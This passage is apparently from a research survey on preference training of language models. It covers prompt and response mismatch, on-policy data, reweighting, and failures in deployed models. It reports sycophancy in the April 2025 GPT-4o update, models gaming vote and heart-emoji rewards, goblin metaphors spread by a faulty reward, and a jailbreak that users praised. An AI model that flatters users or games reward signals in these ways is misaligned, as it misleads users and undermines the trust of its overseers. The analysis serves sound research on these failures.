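A reward model's scores become less reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think this is the main reason that over-optimisation lowers the gold reward. Prompts can also differ from those used in training. For example, a developer may train a model on questions written by another language model, then release it to people who ask about other things and word their questions less carefully. Researchers measure the effect of a prompt mismatch by changing the prompts and having the same model answer them, and the effect of a response mismatch by keeping the prompts and changing the source of the responses.

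### How invented prompts differ from logged ones

To build Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 instructions, its makers started with 175 examples written by people, showed some to an OpenAI model, and had it generate more instructions and answers. Other pipelines start from a list of topics and have a model write questions about each. Logged prompts come from people using a chatbot. Two large public collections of them are WildChat and the one described in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which holds a million conversations from a website where people try out language models.

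*From Real to Synthetic* (2025) compares these datasets with several others, including its own, SynthQuestions. Lexical diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Turns per conversation | Tokens per turn | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users | 2.52 | 519 | 86.6 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users | 2.01 | 248 | 59.9 |
| Alpaca | A language model | 1 | 74 | 64.1 |
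| Evol Instruct | A language model | 1 | 475 | 60.2 |
| UltraChat | A language model | 3.16 | 364 | 73.9 |
| SynthQuestions | A language model | 1 | 802 | 77.2 |

Synthetic datasets often have only one prompt per conversation, unless their makers simulated a longer exchange, while users take two or three turns on average. On the other measures, the two logged datasets differ from each other about as much as they differ from the synthetic ones. The token counts probably include the replies, since most Alpaca instructions are about a sentence long. If so, the counts depend as much on the answering model as on the prompts.

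Logs can also be repetitive. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that randomly chosen WildChat users were not always more diverse than the users in recent synthetic datasets, partly because many WildChat users only talk about coding. Filtering and sampling for variety produced a set of 5,000 users that was more diverse than any of the synthetic sets. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found large families of near-identical automated prompts in WildChat, and kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found 2.3 million unique prompts in 3.2 million WildChat conversations. The longest prompts were mostly attempts to get around a model's safety training, coding requests, or writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text.

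Some of the clearest figures on wording come from *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), which studied queries to a Danish document-search system. Only 21.0% of users' queries were well-formed sentences, and 8.8% were single words. The median user query had 5.5 words, compared with 19 for queries written by GPT-5.2. The gap may be smaller for chatbots, since people probably write more to a chatbot than to a search box.

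The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) offers a rough comparison of users' chat prompts with synthetic ones. Nvidia had one model answer both user prompts from LMSYS and synthetic single-turn prompts, and a reward model rated the answers to the LMSYS prompts as less helpful on average. Nvidia concludes that users' prompts are harder. They may also be vaguer, or the model may have rightly refused some of them, since LMSYS includes unsafe requests.

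### Training on one source or the other

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, trained the same Llama 3 8B model on preference pairs built from either LMSYS prompts or synthetic ones. In both cases the model wrote the responses and a large Nvidia reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the preferred one, and a random other response became the rejected one. The same reward model provided the gold reward in the tests. The training method appears to have been DPO, because the LMSYS figures are identical to those the paper reports for DPO elsewhere.

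| Test | Before preference training | Trained on LMSYS prompts | Trained on synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS prompts, average reward | 5.284 | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 5.487 ± 0.008 |
| LMSYS prompts, win rate | 50% | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 67.3% ± 1.0 |
| AlpacaEval prompts, average reward | 5.383 | 5.600 ± 0.006 | 5.635 ± 0.015 |
| AlpacaEval prompts, win rate | 50% | 71.6% ± 2.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |

The win rates are against the model before preference training, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals over three runs. As Sun, Zhang and colleagues expected, training on LMSYS prompts gave better results on LMSYS prompts than training on synthetic ones. But this test and other parts of the design favoured the LMSYS model. The starting model had learned from answers to 100,000 LMSYS prompts, and the team chose the training settings and stopping point by the reward on LMSYS prompts. Training on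 synthetic prompts still produced 93% of the gain in reward that LMSYS prompts did.

The AlpacaEval test is fairer because its 805 prompts come from neither source. Synthetic prompts did slightly better there. The difference in reward was clear, but the difference in win rate could be chance. But AlpacaEval is not a sample of what users ask. A better test would use logs from a third source, such as WildChat, and choose the settings without looking at LMSYS prompts.

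An average can also hide a failure on rare prompts. Suppose 1% of users' questions contain a false premise, like the one about eating socks, and a model trained on synthetic prompts gets all of them wrong. Its overall win rate would fall by at most one point, which is no larger than most of the margins in the table.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on example answers from WildChat or Alpaca, rather than on preference pairs. To avoid favouring either source, they tested the models on a separate set of 550 questions about contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Models trained on WildChat mostly stayed neutral, while those trained on Alpaca more often took a supportive position. The answers in the datasets lean the same way, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. However, different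 models wrote the answers in the two datasets, and 62% of a sample of the neutral WildChat examples were refusals of some kind. The difference may therefore have little to do with who wrote the prompts.

These experiments measure how much harm a prompt mismatch does, but not how common such mismatches are. To estimate that, a developer could draw a random sample of prompts from the users of a released model and count how many have no close match in the preference data. Bhatia and colleagues searched datasets for examples similar to their test questions, and although their purpose was different, the same method would suit this count. Public logs from a research chatbot would give only a rough answer, because the people and scripts that use it may differ from a product's customers.

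### Responses from several models

Many developers take the preferred response from a stronger model and the rejected one from the model in training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with several others, using DPO on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study used 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback for general ability and 10,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF for safety.

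The source of the responses made almost no difference to general ability. For each model, the average score on five benchmarks varied by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the paper's abstract claims that responses from several models improve performance. Scores on individual benchmarks sometimes moved in opposite directions. When one of the Mistral models was trained on GPT-4o's responses paired with the Mistral model's own, instead of on the original dataset, its score on academic questions fell from 0.47 to 0.37, but its score on TruthfulQA rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

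The safety results differed much more. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The last column shows the average rate of seriously harmful answers across the six models.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Basis for the label | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original dataset's | The model's own | Source of the response | 57% |
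| GPT-4o's | The model's own | Source of the response | 54% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | Source of the response | 55% |
| From a pool of six models of similar size | From the same pool | Reward model | 28% |
| From a pool of 11 models | From the same pool | Reward model | 22% |
| The original dataset's | The original dataset's | Human annotators | 26% |
| The model's own | The model's own | Reward model | 14% |

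Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own responses. The comparison with the top three rows doesn't establish this, because those pairs also lack any judgement of which response is safer. The comparison with the two pools is fairer, since a reward model chose the pairs in each case. Training on a model's own responses produced fewer harmful answers for all six models, but for three of them the advantage over the larger pool was only two or three answers in 100.

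Training on the human-labelled pairs, in which other models wrote both responses, led to less than half as many harmful answers as training on pairs that combined the dataset's preferred responses with the model's own. A difference in source between the two responses in a pair may therefore do more damage than a difference between the dataset and the model.

If GPT-4o wrote every preferred response, a model can fit the labels perfectly by learning to recognise GPT-4o's writing, without learning anything about safety. The training loss did fall almost to zero within a few steps for pairs whose preferred response came from GPT-4o, but it fell slowly for pairs of the model's own responses. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with hardly any overlap.

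This evidence is indirect, because the classifier was a separate model. Its results show that the two sources are easy to tell apart, but not what the language model learned. The team tried removing some likely cues from the pairs that combined the dataset's preferred responses with the model's own. Matching average length changed the rate of harmful answers from 51% to 49%, removing formatting differences changed it to 60%, and matching relevance changed it to 53%. With only 100 requests, all of these changes could be due to chance. A more direct test would be to give the trained model pairs in which GPT-4o's response is harmful and the trained model's own is safe, and see which it favours.

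The choice of safety measure also affects the results. When Wang, Chen and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, the 11-model pool did at least as well as the model's own responses in every case. That measure ignores what the answer contains, so GPT-4o's judgement is probably the better guide. Still, the ranking is less certain than it appears in the table.

### When a model's own responses help

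In principle, on-policy pairs should be more useful than others, because they compare responses that the model in training is likely to produce. *P²-DPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, goes further and claims that a model learns almost nothing through DPO from a preferred response that the base policy would hardly ever write, because the update shrinks towards zero. But the size of the update depends on how far the response's probability has changed since training began. At the start nothing has changed, so a rare response gets the same weight as a common one.

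Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with two rounds of DPO. In each round they used either UltraFeedback's existing responses or new, on-policy responses from the model. The same reward model labelled all the pairs, so errors in UltraFeedback's original labels could not affect the comparison. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

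| Responses in round 1, then round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Existing | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Existing, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then existing | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 always gained more from its own responses, but Zephyr did best when it started with the existing responses and then switched to its own. Sun, Li and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. At first a model needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers, and later it needs high-quality ones, which by then it can write itself. This is plausible because Meta had already trained its Llama model on preferences, while Zephyr had only been fine-tuned on example answers. When a weak model's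 own answers to a prompt are all bad, an existing dataset may still contain a good one.

The Phi-2 results are weaker evidence for the two stages. None of the training raised the model's score by even one point, and with 805 prompts a score near 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The existing responses may have been better for Phi-2, or the training may have failed.

*CroCo* (2026) reports on a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters that was trained on responses from a different model with 3 billion. Its scores rose by at most 1.7 points, and often stayed flat or fell slightly. When trained on its own responses, the larger model improved in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality, noting that the smaller model improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own. That shows the smaller model's responses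 were useful for training that model, but they could still have been worse than the larger model's.

Responses can also go out of date as training changes the model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared training on response pairs that the model wrote beforehand with training on fresh responses that it wrote at every step. With the same loss, fresh responses raised the win rate on LMSYS prompts from 70.2% to 78.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 77.1% to 85.7% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

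In these runs, the gold reward model scored every fresh response, which is impossible when people are the judges. When the team instead scored the responses with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, the win rates were 57.3% and 52.9%, compared with 70.5% and 81.7% for ordinary DPO on the older responses. As training continued, the learned reward kept rising while the gold reward fell. With a fixed set of labels, training on older responses can therefore work better than training on fresh ones scored by a poor reward model.

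### Pairs that hardly differ in values

Even on-policy pairs teach a model little about a question if both responses answer it the same way. Bhatia and colleagues searched UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF for pairs on their contested topics. They had GPT-4o estimate how likely each response was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. In most pairs, the two responses took nearly the same position and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

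Training on these datasets usually changed the models' positions only a little. Bhatia and colleagues tested PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not use a base policy. DPO on UltraFeedback, for example, raised the share of supportive answers by 7 percentage points on abortion, 2 on immigration and 1 on action against climate change. The researchers describe the changes as minimal, but the share supporting climate action rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

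To find out whether the data or the algorithms limited the changes, they had a larger model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on these pairs. DPO raised support on abortion by 84 points when the supportive response was always preferred, and raised opposition by 90 points when the labels were reversed. Because the larger model wrote all the responses, these results show that off-policy data can change a model a great deal when the two responses in each pair contrast enough.

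Training with PPO on the same pairs barely changed the model's position on abortion. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and they found larger changes when they weakened it. Their measure misses some differences in values. For example, two answers can both support immigration while only one treats opponents with respect.

### Fresh data, reweighting and robust training

The most direct remedy for outdated responses is to collect new ones after each round of training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues did this three times with DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, and its win rate on LMSYS prompts rose from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0%. Part of this improvement came from other changes. The later rounds added new prompts, and each round measured the KL penalty from the latest model, which let the model move further from where it began. Results from Sun, Li and colleagues suggest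 that the fresh responses also mattered. After Llama 3 had trained for one round on existing responses, another round on existing responses raised its score by only 0.1 points, while a round on its own responses raised it by 12.8.

Refreshing the responses at every step may not be necessary. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it led refreshing once per round by about 10 points on LMSYS prompts after the first round, but by the third round refreshing once per round did just as well (90.3% against 90.1%). This matters for developers who use human labels, because people can label a new batch each round but not every response during training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that needs fewer resources, in which developers generate one batch of on-policy pairs in advance and mix it with an existing dataset.

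Reweighting keeps the existing data but gives more influence to examples that resemble the target. Suppose a classifier estimates a probability c that a response came from the target distribution and not from the training data. If it has seen equally many examples of both, the weight is

weight = c / (1 − c).

A response with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with c = 0.2 gets 0.25. The same method could correct for a mismatch in prompts, but it becomes inefficient when few examples resemble the target. If only 1,000 of 100,000 pairs resemble it, and the weights give them half of the total influence, the dataset is about as informative as 4,000 equally weighted pairs. If no prompt in the dataset contains a false premise, weighting cannot add one.

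Robust optimisation protects against a mismatch even when its exact form is unknown. It minimises the loss on the worst dataset within a certain KL divergence of the real one, which in practice means giving more weight to examples with a large loss. The weight is proportional to e^(loss/λ), and a smaller λ protects against larger mismatches. Mislabelled pairs also tend to have large losses, so the method can amplify labelling errors. With λ at 1, a wrong label whose loss is 1 higher than that of a correct label gets 2.7 times as much weight.

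Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine the two methods in DoRA, described in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*. DoRA multiplies each example's loss by a weight from classifiers before applying robust optimisation, so an example with a large loss counts for less if it looks unlike the target. They tested it with three training losses on data with four responses per prompt, two of them from an additional language model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a trained Mistral 7B model's responses to the dataset's reference responses.

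| Dataset and loss | Unchanged | Robust only | Reweighted only | Both (DoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, DPO for ranked lists | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF, RRHF | 76.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| HH-RLHF, LIRE | 72.8 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Summaries, DPO for ranked lists | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| Summaries, RRHF | 70.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, LIRE | 82.5 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

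The combination helped in five of the six cases, usually by 2 to 3 points. Robust optimisation alone reduced the win rate by 8 to 17 points in three of them. For summaries with RRHF, each method did great harm alone, but together they gave a small improvement. This is hard to explain and may mean that some runs went badly. On UltraFeedback, DoRA raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score by 2.5 points with LIRE but made almost no difference with the other two losses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers worked less well there because UltraFeedback's preferred responses already come from many different models.

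With ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF, DoRA raised DPO's win rate from 74.8% to 75.4% for Mistral and from 72.9% to 75.4% for Llama. Robust DPO, a method designed for flipped labels, reached 77.8% for Mistral and 74.2% for Llama, so DoRA's gains don't show that mismatch was the main problem in this dataset. DoRA also uses the dataset's preferred responses as its target. If annotators chose the long answer about socks, the classifiers will learn to give more weight to answers like it.

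## Reports from deployed models

Researchers trained most of the models described so far for a single experiment, and few people used them. Developers have also reported faults in models that were in public use. The best-known report concerns GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

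OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the following week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

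OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says votes sometimes favour agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

OpenAI knows what it put into the update and could observe that the new model was more sycophantic, but the cause is not established. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says each change "may have played a part". Neither account reports an ablation, which would mean retraining the model with one change left out at a time.

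An ablation would be useful because changes that look harmless alone can do harm together. Suppose the combined reward scores a frank answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes reduces that gap by 0.3. If the base policy gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the flattering answer 0.7% of the time before the changes, 12% after either change alone and 73% after both. It is also unclear how new the votes were, since the short account describes them as a regular part of training, while the longer one calls them an additional signal in this update.

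None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to some users and compares them with the rest. OpenAI counts thumbs votes in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to win votes may do well whether or not its answers are better. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

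The company promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results are good, and to let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, which would help only if people eventually tire of flattery.

### Votes as training labels

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so a prompt that puts people in a generous mood helps both equally. When users vote on a single response, there is no second response to cancel that effect. Most users also never vote.

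Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model partly on the heart emojis users gave to Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Hearts were concentrated in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave them as they ended a conversation. The reward model learned to distinguish messages with a heart from those without one, so a pleased user who didn't react counted the same as a dissatisfied one.

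Labels of this kind can rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose answer A satisfies 90% of users and answer B only 60%, but B ends more warmly. If 1 in 1,000 satisfied users gives A a heart and 1 in 200 gives B a heart, A gets 90 hearts per 100,000 users and B gets 300.

Han and colleagues combined the heart reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested two versions on real users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a low weight on the heart reward and by 28% with a higher one. If the starting rate was 0.1%, the larger gain is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and the model's tone became bubblier. Han and colleagues also warn that optimising too hard for hearts can make the model repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation.

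Hearts carry some information. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, with 8% higher odds for each additional 10 percentage points. The reward model also predicted changes in the heart rate, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. But people may give hearts, and come back, for reasons other than the quality of the answers.

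Another Meta team had similar trouble with votes on its AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do reward the answer that follows, so a model that predicts votes favours long answers over questions. Votes also cluster around friendly endings. The ratio of positive to negative votes differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the use instead of judging the response. The team did not optimise directly against predicted votes, and used them only to help select fine-tuning examples.

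An app's design also influences who votes. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products and found that feedback controls were often hard to find and unclearly worded. The people who vote are therefore probably unusually motivated or familiar with the product, although a survey of controls can't show how they differ from other users.

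Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal judgements and decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. The subject may explain part of the difference, since these conversations are concentrated in areas like relationships, where people may vote more generously whatever the answer.

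### Feedback in users' own words

Users also give feedback in their replies, for example by complaining or asking again. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such replies in WildChat and LMSYS. Complaints and corrections were common later in conversations, but praise was rare. In LMSYS, some users praised the model for complying with a jailbreak, so treating praised responses as good examples would reinforce that behavior. Training on answers rewritten to address complaints improved results on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks.

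Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is more useful than it looks because AI judges miss the improvements it leads to. They inserted errors into good answers and had Gemini 3 Flash revise them with and without a simulated complaint. It fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, an AI judge preferred that revision to the other just 54.6% of the time.

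With real complaints, the reported success rate rose from 70% to 89%. This result is less certain because another AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and on real examples it agreed only weakly with human annotators (kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the inserted errors).

The study also gives a reason to doubt thumbs-down votes. A language model judged that only 47.9% of real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should have been vegan. The written complaint makes the problem clear, but a thumbs-down would just mark a good recipe as bad.

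### Other behaviours traced to rewards

Nie and colleagues describe what looks like over-optimisation in a live product. On conversations from users, their reward model preferred the twelfth version of the character model to the previous one 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually scored 50–65%. On conversations from internal testing, it preferred the new version only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, while the share of users who engaged hardly changed. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, a threshold based largely on this one failure.

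The twelfth version also used far more emojis, but the reward model may not have caused this. In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, and the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The reward model may still have favoured wording that tends to accompany emojis, but the result suggests that not every bad habit comes from the labels.

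OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed for that personality tended to score outputs that mentioned the creatures higher than outputs for the same task that didn't.

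The habit spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Developers who reuse a model's outputs as training data can therefore pass on a flaw even after removing the reward that caused it. The Nerdy reward was clearly faulty, but OpenAI does not say whether it was based on human preferences, so flawed preference data may not have been the cause.

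Votes that compare two responses to the same prompt can also mislead. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a high score on Chatbot Arena, but the score came from an experimental variant that Meta described as optimised for conversation. The released version ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private Meta models on the Arena's main leaderboard and another 16 on its image leaderboard.

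Testing many variants and announcing the best one is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high. Meta did not publish the variant's tuning data, so outsiders cannot tell whether preference pairs produced its conversational style.

### What developers publish

These reports show that such failures reach users, but they are little help in estimating how often, because developers can report only the failures they notice and choose to disclose. In May 2025, OpenAI reported that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the previous year. It publicly withdrew one of them, but the failure rate could be higher than one in five because milder faults in the other four may have escaped notice.

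Meta's report on its characters is more informative because it gives results for all eight versions deployed after the launch, one of which failed. With so few versions, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 50%. The test measured engagement, so a version that kept people talking by flattering them would have counted as a success.

Outsiders can't examine the data themselves. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update do not give the number of votes, the weight of the vote signal or any of the responses that users voted on. Even models whose weights anyone can download lack a full public record of their human preference data. According to Lambert, one obstacle is that contracts with data suppliers often forbid publication by default. He adds that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

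### Automatic checks and human judgement

For some tasks, developers can judge responses without asking for anyone's opinion. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and developers can use the result as a reward or pair a correct response with an incorrect one. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can have a model write one poem with that rule and another without it, then label the first as preferred. But in his example, the poem written without the rule was also worse in other ways, so even an automatically made pair can contain a spurious feature.

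Developers use checks like these where they can, but the checks cover only part of what people want from a model. A program can check a sum or a line of code more easily than whether a reply is tactful or too flattering. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that training now often includes synthetic data based on written principles, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role".

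Preferences from trained annotators remained the main reward for Meta's characters, but they went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of test pairs from the September batch but only 57.2% of those from October. On pairs from annotators' live chats with the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. Adding the October comparisons to the training data raised accuracy on that month's pairs to 72.1%, and to 64.4% for the live chats.

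Nie and colleagues also tested whether those labels need several annotators. They had three annotators judge each pair, then trained one reward model only on the unanimous pairs and another on all pairs, using one annotator's label chosen at random for each. Both were right on about 71% of unanimous test pairs, compared with 67% for an untrained baseline. When test pairs were scored against one randomly chosen annotator's label, all three models got 59–60%, so noise in the test labels hid nearly all of the improvement. Extra annotators were therefore more useful for testing than for training, though Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement in the training data too.
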